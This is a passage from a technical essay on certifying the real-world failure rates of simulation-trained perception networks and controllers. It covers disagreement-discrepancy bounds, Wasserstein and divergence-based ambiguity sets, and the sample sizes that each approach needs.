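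Adding a safety margin learned from other datasets improves the competitors' coverage. With a margin intended to give 95% coverage, ATC reached 94.4% and had the same mean absolute error as the logit version of DIS². But when ATC underestimated the error, it did so by almost 9 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 for DIS².

A coverage of 0.989 is one miss in 90 cases, about what δ = 0.01 allows, but it is weaker evidence about a new shift than it looks. Even if the 90 cases were independent draws from all the shifts a developer might meet, one miss would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5%. The cases are not independent, because several networks share each dataset.

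The bounds that achieve this coverage are loose. On average, the logit bound was 15 percentage points from the true error, nearly always above it, and the feature bound was 28 points above. Part of this gap comes from small samples, since some shifts had as few as 68 target images, and at that size the sampling term alone is at least 0.18. Without the sampling term, the logit version's mean absolute error falls to 8.3 points, but it then underestimates the true error in about a quarter of cases.

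### Why adversarial training undermines the bound

For networks trained with the domain-adversarial methods DANN and CDAN, the logit version's coverage falls to 0.75, and the misses average 5.3 percentage points. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this. Any critic can serve as a discriminator that labels an image simulated when the critic agrees with the network and real when it disagrees. By the same calculation as for the earlier discriminators, its balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ(h, h′))/2, so a critic with a discrepancy of 0.5 would have a balanced accuracy of 75%. Adversarial training changes the features so that discriminators do badly, which forces every critic's discrepancy to be small, but the network's error on real images need not fall. In Zhao and colleagues' example of the two intervals, every critic on the matched features has a discrepancy of zero, so DIS² would report a bound of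 0% for a network that is always wrong on real inputs.

Critics trained on features still covered every case, but with an average gap of 19 points. Adapting a network to real roads, as Acuna and colleagues did, may lower its real error while making the logit bound less trustworthy.

### What the sampling term allows

With n_S held-out simulated images and n_D held-out real ones, the sampling term is

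√((n_S + 4n_D) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_D)).

It comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A real image adds either 0 or 1 to the count of disagreements. A simulated image can push the total up if the network is wrong on it, or down if the critic disagrees with the network, and this wider range produces the factor of 4.

For δ = 0.01 and n images on each side, the term is √(11.5/n), which is 0.034 for 10,000 images and 0.0034 for a million. The 2010 theorem's term was 0.216 for a million images and a very simple class, at the less demanding δ = 0.05. The DIS² term is much smaller because the critic is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out images, so the estimate has to be right for only one pair of classifiers.

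Suppose a perception network is wrong on 2% of simulated images. Even if the critic finds no discrepancy, the bound is 5.4% with 10,000 images from each domain and 2.3% with a million. Sampling error is therefore manageable for error rates of a few percent, and the critic's discrepancy is the larger problem. For the bound to stay below 5% with a million images, the discrepancy must be below 2.7 percentage points, but the benchmark bounds were off by about 8 points on average, even without the sampling term.

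Simulated images are cheap, so a developer might generate as many as needed. The term then approaches √(ln(1/δ)/(2n_D)), or 0.015 for 10,000 real images. Hoeffding's inequality would add exactly the same amount to the error measured on 10,000 *labelled* real images. Labelling the images would therefore give a bound of the same statistical precision without a critic or an assumption about one, so DIS² saves only the cost of the labels.

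For a failure rate of one in a million, the published term requires about 1.2 × 10¹³ simulated images and as many real ones. A sharper inequality could require far fewer. If the network made no errors on n simulated images and the critic never disagreed with it on n real ones, exact binomial bounds would give about 10.6/n at 99% confidence, so 10.6 million images of each kind would be enough. But the critic is trained to disagree with the network on real images, and it would have to agree on all 10.6 million. A direct test would need 4.6 million labelled real images without an error.

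### Only one dataset goes from synthetic to real

Of the 11 datasets, only VisDA has rendered images as its source and real images as its targets. Its two target sets show the same kinds of objects as the renderings. In the other datasets, the shift is between different kinds of photographs, between photographs and artwork, or between clean and artificially corrupted images.

Rosenfeld and Garg's table combines all the datasets, so we can learn little from its coverage figures about synthetic-to-real shifts in particular. There are six VisDA cases, from two targets and three non-adversarial training methods. Even if the bound held in all six, the miss rate for such cases could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

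The VisDA networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet's photographs, an advantage that a purely simulated training set would not provide. The task was to name an object in an image, whereas a driving network marks vehicles across a whole scene, and its most important errors may involve a few distant pixels. Someone would have to define agreement and disagreement for such outputs before the method could bound a driving network's error rate.

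The assumption that one labelling is correct in both settings is reasonable for naming objects, but it fails if the simulator labels cars hidden behind a bus and human annotators do not. *ODD* derives a more general version of the bound for this case, but that version adds λ and so again needs labels on real data.

### Tighter bounds and new violations

*ODD* also changes how the critic is trained. The original method trains the critic to both agree and disagree with the network on images that could come from either simulation or deployment, which can make the critic too pessimistic. *ODD* trains a discriminator and gives less weight to disagreement on real images that look simulated. For networks without adversarial training, this lowered the logit bound's mean absolute error from 0.153 to 0.119, but coverage fell from 0.989 to 0.934.

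The new training also relies on the assumption that, where the two settings overlap, the network makes no more errors on real images than on simulated ones. This is plausible for photographs collected in two different years, but with a simulator it is part of what the developer is trying to establish.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw that makes the original bound too low. Training can't maximise disagreement directly, because a count of disagreements doesn't change smoothly with the critic's weights. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use a smooth loss that compares the critic's score for the network's answer with its average score for all other classes. But the critic disagrees whenever any one other class scores higher than the network's answer.

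With more than two classes, this loss can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. With ten classes, for example, disagreeing on an image that is between 1 and 1.8 times as common in deployment as in simulation would increase the discrepancy, but the critic that minimises the loss agrees.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalises only the probability the critic gives to the network's answer, and prove that it removes this flaw. In a replication on the 11 datasets, the new loss gave a larger discrepancy than the original in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. For adversarially trained networks, it reduced the number of violated bounds from 13 to 6. With both losses, bounds were violated more often than δ allows when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found violation rates at or below δ for networks without adversarial training.

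A better critic also makes most of the bounds looser. The table shows some results from a second set of experiments by Marchant and colleagues, which used networks trained only on source data.

| Source and target | True error | Bound, original loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, newly collected test set | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, heavily pixelated versions | 32.0% | 47.9% | 76.9% |
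| CIFAR-100 photographs, motion-blurred versions | 35.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Older satellite images, images from 2016 to 2018 | 47.1% | 74.5% | 95.3% |
| Product photographs, other real photographs | 24.6% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Entity13, new subtypes of the same 13 classes | 46.5% | 48.4% | 44.2% |

The new loss gave vacuous bounds for 7 of the 17 shifts, compared with 3 for the original. In the Entity13 row, the new bound is 2.3 percentage points below the true error. Marchant and colleagues warn against comparing individual rows, since they ran each case once and training has several sources of randomness.

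They also looked for target images on which the true error would exceed the bound. Changing half the images in the newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, raised the true error to 35.7%, above the bounds of 28.5% with the new loss and 20.2% with the original. Small changes to the inputs can therefore make the assumption false, although images in ordinary deployment are not chosen this way.

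Recent theory has not found a way around the unknown labels. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which also estimates performance under shift, still has λ in its bound on the gap between the two error rates. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the version with one fixed classifier. For each critic f in a class, he subtracts the critic's own error on the labelled source data from its disagreement with the network on the target:

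ε_D(h) ≤ the largest value, over f, of [D(h ≠ f) − ε_S(f)] + λ.

If the critic in the earlier example errs on 3% of simulated images and attains the maximum in both bounds, the part a developer can estimate falls from 10% to 9% − 3% = 6%, but λ remains unknown.

He also describes learning algorithms that may refuse to give an answer. They must accept when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, and their error guarantee must hold whenever they accept. For linear classifiers in d dimensions with normally distributed training inputs, the known method's running time grows roughly as d to the power 1/ε², where ε is the permitted excess error. At ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, and the guarantee still includes λ.

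## A braking controller and the Wasserstein distance

A controller turns sensor readings into commands such as brake pressure. Its runs usually produce more information than a pass or a fail. For example, when a car brakes for a stationary obstacle, the stopping margin, M, is the distance left between them once the car stops. If the car hits the obstacle, M is negative and measures how much more room the car needed. A run fails if M is zero or below.

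Suppose the simulated margin follows a normal distribution with a mean of 6 m and a standard deviation of 1.5 m. A failure is then a margin at least four standard deviations below the mean, and the simulated failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000. If real margins are close to simulated ones, the real failure rate should be low too. The Wasserstein distance measures, in metres, how close the two distributions are.

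### The cost of moving margins

The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average absolute difference in margin that we can get by pairing every simulated run with a real run. For a single number such as the margin, the best pairing matches the runs in sorted order. If three simulated runs stop with 5, 6 and 8 m to spare and three real ones with 4, 6 and 7.5 m, the distance is (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5 m.

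The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem gives a second definition of the same number:

W(S, D) = the largest value, over f, of (average of f under S − average of f under D),

where f ranges over all functions that satisfy |f(m) − f(m′)| ≤ |m − m′|. This is the form of an integral probability metric. If a function changes by at most L per metre, its simulated and real averages differ by at most L × W.

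The failure function has no such L, because it jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin rises past zero. If every simulated car stops 1 mm short of the obstacle and every real car just touches it, the Wasserstein distance is 1 mm, but the failure rate is 0% in simulation and 100% in reality. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives a similar example, in which the true expected loss is 0 but the worst-case expected loss within any positive Wasserstein distance is 1.

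### A bound that uses near misses

The repair is to replace the jump with a ramp. Choose any r above zero, and let g(m) be 1 for margins of zero or below, fall in a straight line to 0 at m = r, and stay at 0 from there on. Its slope is 1/r, so its real average exceeds its simulated average by at most W/r. The ramp is never below the failure function, and it is never above the function that is 1 whenever the margin is less than r. Therefore

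real failure rate ≤ average of g under D ≤ average of g under S + W/r ≤ S(M < r) + W/r.

A developer can choose r to make the bound as small as possible. For W = 0.3 m the choices look like this:

| r | Simulated chance of a margin below r | W/r | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.04% | 30% | 30.0% |
| 2 m | 0.4% | 15% | 15.4% |
| 3 m | 2.3% | 10% | 12.3% |
| 4 m | 9.1% | 7.5% | 16.6% |

The best choice is close to 3 m, which gives a bound of about 0.12, nearly 4,000 times the simulated rate. The bound isn't vacuous, but it is too loose to justify approving a brake.

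Some of this looseness comes from the last step of the derivation. If we keep the ramp's simulated average and choose r = 4 m, the bound is 1.6% + 7.5% = 9.1%. No better bound is possible from W alone. If the 9.1% of simulated runs with the smallest margins, which average 3.3 m, had margins of exactly zero in reality and every other run stayed the same, the average displacement over all runs would be 9.1% × 3.3 m = 0.3 m, which equals W, and the real failure rate would be 9.1%.

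### Average and maximum displacement

That worst case is possible because W limits only the average displacement. With W = 0.3 m, one run in a hundred could move by 30 m if the rest stayed still.

The result is very different if no run's margin moves by more than 0.3 m. A real failure must then correspond to a simulated run with a margin of at most 0.3 m, so

real failure rate ≤ S(M ≤ 0.3 m) = 7.2 in 100,000.

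This is only a little more than twice the simulated rate. The table compares the two kinds of limit.

| Displacement | Worst case if this is the average | Worst case if this is the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 9.1% | 0.0072% |
| 3 cm | 1.4% | 0.0034% |
| 3 mm | 0.23% | 0.0032% |

If the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 runs, a maximum displacement of 42 cm would be small enough, but an average displacement would have to be below 0.017 mm.

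A maximum is harder to establish, because it has to hold on rare black ice as well as on ordinary roads. If a share p of runs may break the 0.3 m limit, the bound becomes 0.0072% + p. An engineer could estimate p by recording the conditions of real braking runs and replaying each one in the simulator. If 3,000 such pairs all stay within the limit, p is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, and the bound is 0.107%. But if none of those 3,000 real runs hit the obstacle, the same rule bounds the failure rate at 0.1% without a simulator.

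The limit therefore cannot come from counting complete runs. One possibility is to bound the simulator's error at each step and then work out how far those errors can move the car. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives one-step limits on the gap between a mathematical model's next state and the average next state of a stochastic simulator. These limits hold over the whole state space with a stated probability, but they compare a model with a simulator, not a simulator with a real car. A later section covers limits measured on hardware.

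### Ambiguity sets and their radius

An ambiguity set is a collection of distributions that might describe deployment. A Wasserstein ambiguity set, or ball, contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of a reference distribution. If the real distribution is in the ball, the real failure rate is at most the highest failure rate over the ball. In the braking example, the reference is the simulated distribution, ε is 0.3 m and the highest failure rate is 9.1%.

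Computing a worst case over infinitely many distributions sounds difficult, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for many losses it reduces to a finite convex optimization problem. For an event defined by linear inequalities, such as "the margin is zero or below", it can be a linear program. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a related formula for continuous losses:

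worst-case average loss = the smallest value, over γ ≥ 0, of γε + average of φ_γ under the reference,

where φ_γ(z₀) is the largest value, over z, of loss(z) − γ × (cost of moving from z₀ to z). The number γ acts as a price per metre for moving a run. If the loss is failure, z is the margin and γ = 1/r, then φ_γ is exactly the ramp g. A simulated run with a margin of 1 m can be turned into a failure at a price of 1/r, so it counts as 1 − 1/r of a failure when r is above 1 m.

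These calculations take ε as given. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also derive a radius from data. They centre the ball on N observed samples of an m-dimensional quantity and set

ε = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/max(m, 2)),

once N is at least ln(c₁/β)/c₂. The ball then contains the true distribution with confidence 1 − β. The result requires extreme values to be exponentially rare, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how rare they are. The theorem leaves out m = 2, where a slightly more complicated formula holds.

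They consider this radius too conservative in practice. The ball is larger than the stated confidence requires, and the worst case can be a valid bound even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation, testing candidate values on resampled or held-out data. A radius chosen this way no longer has the theorem's guarantee.

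A more basic problem for a simulation study is that the theorem assumes the samples come from the distribution of interest. If they come from a simulator, the radius covers only the sampling error of the simulated runs.

A radius that covers both kinds of error needs real samples too. By the triangle inequality,

W(S, D) ≤ W(S, simulated sample) + W(simulated sample, real sample) + W(real sample, D).

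A computer can calculate the middle term. A fast simulator makes the first term small, but the last term depends on the number of real runs.

### How slowly samples approach the truth

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the average Wasserstein distance between N samples and the distribution they came from. If extreme values are rare enough, this average shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N in one dimension. In d dimensions, where d is at least 3, the rate is N^(−1/d), which Sriperumbudur and colleagues also found.

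They also show that the slow rate is unavoidable for some distributions. One example is the uniform distribution on a d-dimensional cube, which can be cut into about N smaller cubes with sides proportional to N^(−1/d). With a probability that does not shrink as N grows, about half of the small cubes contain no sample. A fixed share of the probability in each empty cube then has to move a distance of order N^(−1/d) to reach the nearest sample.

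Leaving constants aside, the rates are:

| Samples | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 12 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.46 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.18 |

A trajectory is a long list of robot states, so it usually has far more than twelve dimensions. Even with twelve, reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 10²⁴ samples. Real trajectories may need fewer samples if only a few things vary at random, since Fournier and Guillin note that convergence can be much faster for irregular distributions. A developer would have to show that the faster rate applies before using it in a guarantee.

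### Measuring the distance on the margin itself

The margin is one-dimensional, so the empirical estimate of its Wasserstein distance converges at the favourable 1/√N rate. But measuring real margins requires real braking runs, and each run also shows whether the car hit the obstacle.

Suppose the simulator is perfect, so that the true distance is zero. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, the average distance between n real margins and their own distribution is about 1.9/√n metres. With 100 real runs this is 19 cm, and the worst case over a ball of that radius is a failure rate of 6.2%. If none of the 100 runs fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%. With 10,000 runs, the worst case over the ball is about 1.0%, while the rule of three gives 0.03% if no run fails. A guarantee would need a radius somewhat larger than the average sampling error, which would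 raise the worst-case rates further.

A bound of one in 10,000 requires a radius below 0.017 mm. At this rate, the sampling error falls that low only after about 13 billion real braking runs. For the same bound, direct testing needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or 47,000 with one.

Real margins contain more information than a count of failures. If an engineer knew that the margins were normally distributed, 100 runs with a mean of 6 m and a standard deviation of 1.5 m would put the failure rate below roughly 0.02%, with 95% confidence. That figure depends on the distribution still being normal four standard deviations from the mean, where 100 runs will almost certainly contain no data.

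A new controller also produces new margins, so a developer who retunes the brake has to measure the distance again.

### From road conditions to margins

A developer could instead measure the distance between simulated and real conditions and use it to bound the distance between simulated and real margins. If the margin changes by at most L metres for each unit of change in the conditions, the distance between the margins is at most L times the distance between the conditions.

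A car at speed v on a road with friction coefficient μ needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 m/s and μ = 0.7 this is 29 m. Near these values, the stopping distance falls by about 42 m per unit increase in μ, so a 1% error in μ (0.007) moves the margin by 0.3 m. A Wasserstein distance of 0.3 m would therefore already require a rather accurate simulator.

L must hold over the whole range of conditions. At μ = 0.2, typical of a very slippery road, the stopping distance changes by about 510 m per unit of friction. If the range extends that far, an average friction error of 0.01 allows a Wasserstein distance of 5.1 m between the margins. At a Wasserstein distance of 6 m, every run could fail. This calculation still assumes that the formula for the stopping distance is right, which is the labelling problem from the first section.

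L depends on the controller as well as the road. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) uses this for linear systems over a fixed number of time steps. Its bound adds a Wasserstein penalty proportional to the Lipschitz constant L of the controller and the controlled system together, so a designer can favor controllers less sensitive to disturbances. The theory covers losses that change at a limited rate, so a failure rate would still need a ramp or a similar substitute.

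For robots that act over many steps, *SPiDR* gives a bound on the total expected safety cost, in which later costs count for less by a discount factor. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

L × discount/(1 − discount) × (average one-step Wasserstein distance between simulated and real dynamics),

where L limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the robot's state. With a discount factor of 0.99 the multiplier is 99 × L. If L is 1 per metre, a one-step error of only 1 mm adds 0.099 to the cost.

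Both L and the one-step distance refer to the real system, and *SPiDR* acknowledges that estimating them takes real data. The method instead uses the disagreement among simulators with different physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. If the mismatch with reality is bounded, a large enough multiple of this disagreement is at least as large as the true gap, but how large the multiple must be depends on that mismatch. If all the simulators use the same wrong tyre model, their predictions can agree closely and still be far from how the real car brakes.

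### Controllers trained against a Wasserstein ball

Wasserstein balls have been more useful for training than for certification. Sinha and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart. During training, they replaced each simulated next state with a nearby, less favourable one, with a penalty, weighted by γ, on the distance moved. They then changed the physics and compared this robust controller with an ordinary one. An episode ends when the pole falls too far, the cart moves too far, or 400 steps have passed.

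| Physics | Ordinary controller, average steps | Robust controller, average steps |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The improvement is large, and performance under the original physics did not suffer. But these results were measured only in simulation, for selected changes to the physics. With the heavy pole, the robust controller still lost its balance in some episodes, and no certificate indicated in advance how often this would happen.

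The paper proves a certificate for its supervised-learning version, which adds a statistical term to γε and the average of φ_γ. This term has to cover every model that training could have produced, and Sinha and colleagues warn that it may be too large for security-critical use. A finished controller avoids that problem because the term has to cover only one model. With a million simulated runs, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.12 percentage points to the average of the ramp, but the radius is still unknown.

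Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, applied the idea to a robot arm that picks up objects. Distances between raw 3D shapes are a poor guide to how hard the shapes are to grasp, so they trained a network to compress each object into 128 numbers and defined the Wasserstein ball on those. A second network uses the same numbers to predict how poorly the arm will grasp an object, with a limit on how fast the prediction can change as the numbers change. Their method, DRAGEN, adjusts the numbers to make the predicted grasp worse, turns the results back into 3D shapes and retrains the arm's policy with the new shapes included.

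They first defined the cost as 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one, but with that cost the method did not generate varied and relevant shapes. They replaced it with the lowest friction coefficient at which the grasp succeeds, tested in steps of 0.05 from 0.10 to 0.55. Like the stopping distance, this coefficient is a margin, because it shows how close a successful grasp was to failing.

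They tested the policies on a real Franka Panda arm with 40 household objects, using three separately trained policies for each method.

| Objects added during training | Success rates of the three policies |
|---|---|
| None | 85%, 85%, 82.5% |
| Random combinations of simple shapes | 90%, 90%, 90% |
| Objects from EGAD, an existing grasping dataset | 92.5%, 90%, 90% |
| Objects generated by DRAGEN | 97.5%, 97.5%, 95% |

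The differences are consistent across the three policies, though all of them were tested on the same 40 objects. Policies failed to grasp one wooden cube, almost as wide as the gripper, whether they were trained with DRAGEN, with random shapes or with no added objects.

Ren and Majumdar do not derive a bound on real failures from the ball. Searching the whole ball was intractable, so they used a penalty for distance, as Sinha and colleagues do. They set a target for how much the predicted cost should rise, rather than a radius based on real objects. The choice of target strongly affected results in a related task, where a pendulum with a camera had to balance itself using a handwritten digit as a visual landmark. A target of 20% of the cost range gave a score of 0.84, compared with 0.73 without added images, but a target of 50% gave 0.51. A larger ball may be more likely to contain the real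 distribution, but a controller trained against it can perform worse.

The real trials on the arm alone support a bound. If the 40 objects were a random sample of those the arm will handle, one failure in 40 would imply with 95% confidence that a single policy's failure rate is below about 11%.

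## A one-in-a-million failure rate under density-based ambiguity sets

A density-based ambiguity set limits how much the probability of each run can grow or shrink between simulation and deployment, whereas a Wasserstein set limits how far probability can move. Let L be a run's probability density in deployment divided by its density in simulation. Importance weighting requires the value of L for every kind of run, but a density-based set requires only a limit on how far L can be from 1. The bound is the highest failure rate that any distribution within that limit can have.

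These sets ignore distances between runs, so they can handle failure's jump from 0 to 1 without a ramp. A developer can limit any of five common quantities:

- the largest density ratio, which is the highest value of L for any run
- the chi-square divergence, which is the average of (L − 1)² over simulated runs
- the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(real, simulated), which is the average of ln L over real runs, in units called nats
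- the total variation distance, which is half the average of |L − 1| over simulated runs if overlap holds
- the squared Hellinger distance, which is 1 minus the average of √L over simulated runs.

The limit is the radius of the set.

### Why two outcomes are enough

The worst-case failure rate depends only on the simulated failure rate p, even though runs can differ from one another in thousands of ways. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) give a short proof of this known result in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*.

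For any deployment distribution in the set, we can replace L on every failing run with its average over the failing runs, and do the same for the successful runs, without changing the real failure rate q. The four divergences are all averages of convex functions of L, so the replacement cannot increase them. It cannot increase the largest ratio either, so the new distribution is still in the set. This distribution multiplies the probability of every failing run by q/p and that of every successful run by (1 − q)/(1 − p), which leaves q as the only unknown.

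If the ratio can be at most β, the condition is q/p ≤ β, so the worst case is q = βp (or 1, if βp exceeds 1).

The chi-square divergence becomes

p(q/p − 1)² + (1 − p)((1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1)² = (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)).

Setting the chi-square divergence equal to the radius c gives q = p + √(c p(1 − p)). Aigner-Horev and colleagues define this divergence as half the usual value, so their formula has an extra factor of 2 under the root.

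For KL with radius k, the worst q solves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = k.

This has no simple closed form, but when both rates are small it is approximately q(ln(q/p) − 1) = k, which a computer can solve instantly.

For two outcomes, the total variation distance is |q − p|, so a radius of t gives q = p + t, which is the simplest bound from the first section.

For a squared Hellinger distance of h, the condition is √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) = 1 − h, and its larger solution is

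q = p + (2h − h²)(1 − 2p) + 2(1 − h)√((2h − h²) p(1 − p)).

The table gives the worst case for three simulated failure rates, in failures per million real runs.

| Limit on the shift | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 2 | 200 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Chi-square 0.01 | 1,100 | 101 | 3.2 |
| KL(real, simulated) 0.01 nats | 3,760 | 1,570 | 790 |
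| Total variation 0.01 | 10,100 | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| Squared Hellinger 0.01 | 22,800 | 20,200 | 19,900 |

For a system that fails once in a million simulated runs, the bound on the real failure rate ranges from 2 in a million to about 2 in 100, depending on the ambiguity set. The ratio bound is proportional to the simulated failure rate p, and the chi-square bound shrinks roughly with the square root of p. Making p a thousand times smaller only halves the KL bound. The total variation bound never falls below 1%, and the Hellinger bound never falls below 1.99%.

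Chi-square penalises large density ratios more heavily than KL does. Making one-in-a-million failures 100 times as common gives a chi-square divergence of 0.0098, nearly the whole radius, but a KL divergence of only 0.0004 nats. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) makes the same point about training, where an adversary limited by KL tends to put large weights on a small part of the data. The order of the distributions also matters. Limiting KL(simulated, real) to 0.01 nats, instead of KL(real, simulated), raises the worst-case failure rate from 0.16% to about 1%.

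Limits on higher powers of L penalise large ratios more heavily. If the average of L⁴ over simulated runs is at most 1.12, the worst case for p = 1 in a million is 19 in a million. If the average of L¹⁰ is at most 1.9, the worst case is about 4 in a million. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) develops bounds for rare events from Rényi divergences, which are rescaled logarithms of such averages. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) uses these divergences to bound how strongly a model's parameters affect any event of a given rarity, without a separate simulation for each event.

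### One change in the weather, measured five ways

A radius of 0.01 allows a different amount of shift under each divergence, so the table above cannot show which limit best suits a given shift. The braking example from the first section, with its dry, wet and icy roads, allows a fairer comparison. Its failure rate was 0.028% in simulation and 0.0505% in reality.

| Quantity | Value for this shift | Worst-case failure rate |
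|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 3 | 0.084% |
| Chi-square | 0.053 | 0.41% |
| KL(real, simulated) | 0.019 nats | 0.79% |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0041 | 1.15% |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 5.03% |

The ratio bound is less than twice the real rate because the limit on the ratio applies directly to the runs that fail. The limit constrains ordinary runs only loosely. A ratio of at most 2 still allows a total variation distance of one half, for example if half of the simulated runs never happen in reality and the other half are twice as common there.

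### How far more simulation helps

Suppose the requirement is at most one failure in a million real runs. If the density ratio is at most 2, the developer needs a simulated failure rate of at most one in 2 million. By the rule of three, showing this takes 6 million simulated runs without a failure.

With a chi-square radius of 0.01, the simulated rate has to be about 1 in 10 billion, and showing this takes 30 billion runs without a failure. That may be feasible for a fast simulator. Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove a similar scaling for learning a classifier when some classifier in the class makes no errors. For a fixed chi-square radius, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the target worst-case error, instead of the usual 1/ε.

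Guaranteeing a real failure rate of one in a million would take more than 10⁴³⁴⁹ simulated runs without a failure if the ambiguity set has a KL radius of 0.01. If the set is defined by total variation or Hellinger distance, no number of runs is enough unless the radius is tiny.

A smaller radius lowers the worst-case failure rate for every divergence, but it has to be very small. To keep the worst case at or below 2 in a million when the simulated rate is 1 in a million, the radius can be at most 10⁻⁶ for chi-square or total variation, 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ for KL and 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ for squared Hellinger.

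### Why the radius is hard to establish

The ratio limit gives the best numbers, but it is an assumption about the rarest runs, for which there is the least data. Suppose the car's stopping margins are normally distributed with the same spread in simulation and reality, but with a mean of 6 m in simulation and 5.7 m in reality. The density ratio is close to 1 for typical runs and passes 2 only when the margin is below 0.65 m, which happens in about one real run in 2,600. A log of 1,000 real runs would probably contain no such run, so a developer could easily conclude that 2 was a safe limit.

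The resulting bound would be false. The simulated failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000 gives a bound of 6.3 in 100,000, but the real rate is 7.2 in 100,000. No fixed limit on the ratio holds for all runs, because the ratio keeps growing as the margin falls.

Averages such as the chi-square divergence also depend on rare runs. Suppose freezing fog occurs in one real run in 10,000. If it occurs in one simulated run in a million, it adds 0.0098 to the chi-square divergence, but if it occurs in only one in a billion, it adds 10. A log of 1,000 real runs has a 90% chance of containing no freezing fog, so the same log is compatible with a divergence near zero and with one of 10.

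Skorski (2017), in *On the Complexity of Estimating Renyi Divergences*, proves that this problem is general. He assumes that one distribution is known exactly and the other only from samples, which is the best case for a simulation study. For Rényi divergences of order above 1, which include a function of chi-square, the number of samples needed to estimate the divergence depends heavily on events that are unlikely under the known distribution, and in general it has no upper limit, whatever the estimation method.

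If some real inputs fall outside the simulator's range, the largest ratio, the chi-square divergence and KL(real, simulated) are all infinite, so any set with a finite radius excludes the real distribution. Aigner-Horev and colleagues point out that an event with probability zero under the reference distribution also has probability zero under every distribution in such a set. The bound for a failure that the simulator cannot produce is therefore zero at any radius.

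Total variation and Hellinger distances stay finite in this case. If 0.1% of real runs are outside the range and the rest match the simulator, the total variation distance is 0.001 and the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.0005. A bound based on either distance has to allow for every run outside the range failing, so it can't put the real failure rate below 0.1%, even if the system never fails in simulation.

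### Hellinger certificates for black-box models

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hellinger distance to bound the error of large neural networks. The method works for any bounded loss and needs only the loss's average and variance on data from the original distribution, with no access to the network's internals. For 0-1 losses, its formula with unlimited data is the same as the two-outcome solution above, so no tighter bound follows from the error rate and the Hellinger distance alone.

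They computed certificates at 99% confidence for an EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, and language models on Yelp reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They report these as the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind for a problem as large as ImageNet. Each certificate is a curve of worst-case error against distance, so a user must still know which distance applies.

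With a finite test set, the published version adds allowances for errors in estimating the average and the variance. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.01, the certificate is about 4.5%. For a failure rate, an exact binomial bound can replace both allowances, lowering the certificate to 2.6%, of which the floor accounts for nearly 2 points.

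To test the bounds, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in the class frequencies of CIFAR-10 and Yelp. The certificates held, with a clear gap between the certified and measured errors. The researchers explain the gap by noting that random changes may miss the worst case and that the Hellinger ball also covers many shifts other than changes in class frequencies.

The second reason can make a large difference. Suppose again that pedestrians appear in 50% of simulated frames and 5% of real ones, and that frames of each class otherwise look the same in both settings. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.153. For a network that errs on 1% of simulated frames, the certificate is 37.6%. But frames without pedestrians are 1.9 times as common in reality as in simulation, and frames with pedestrians are less common, so the density ratio bounds the real error at 1.9%.

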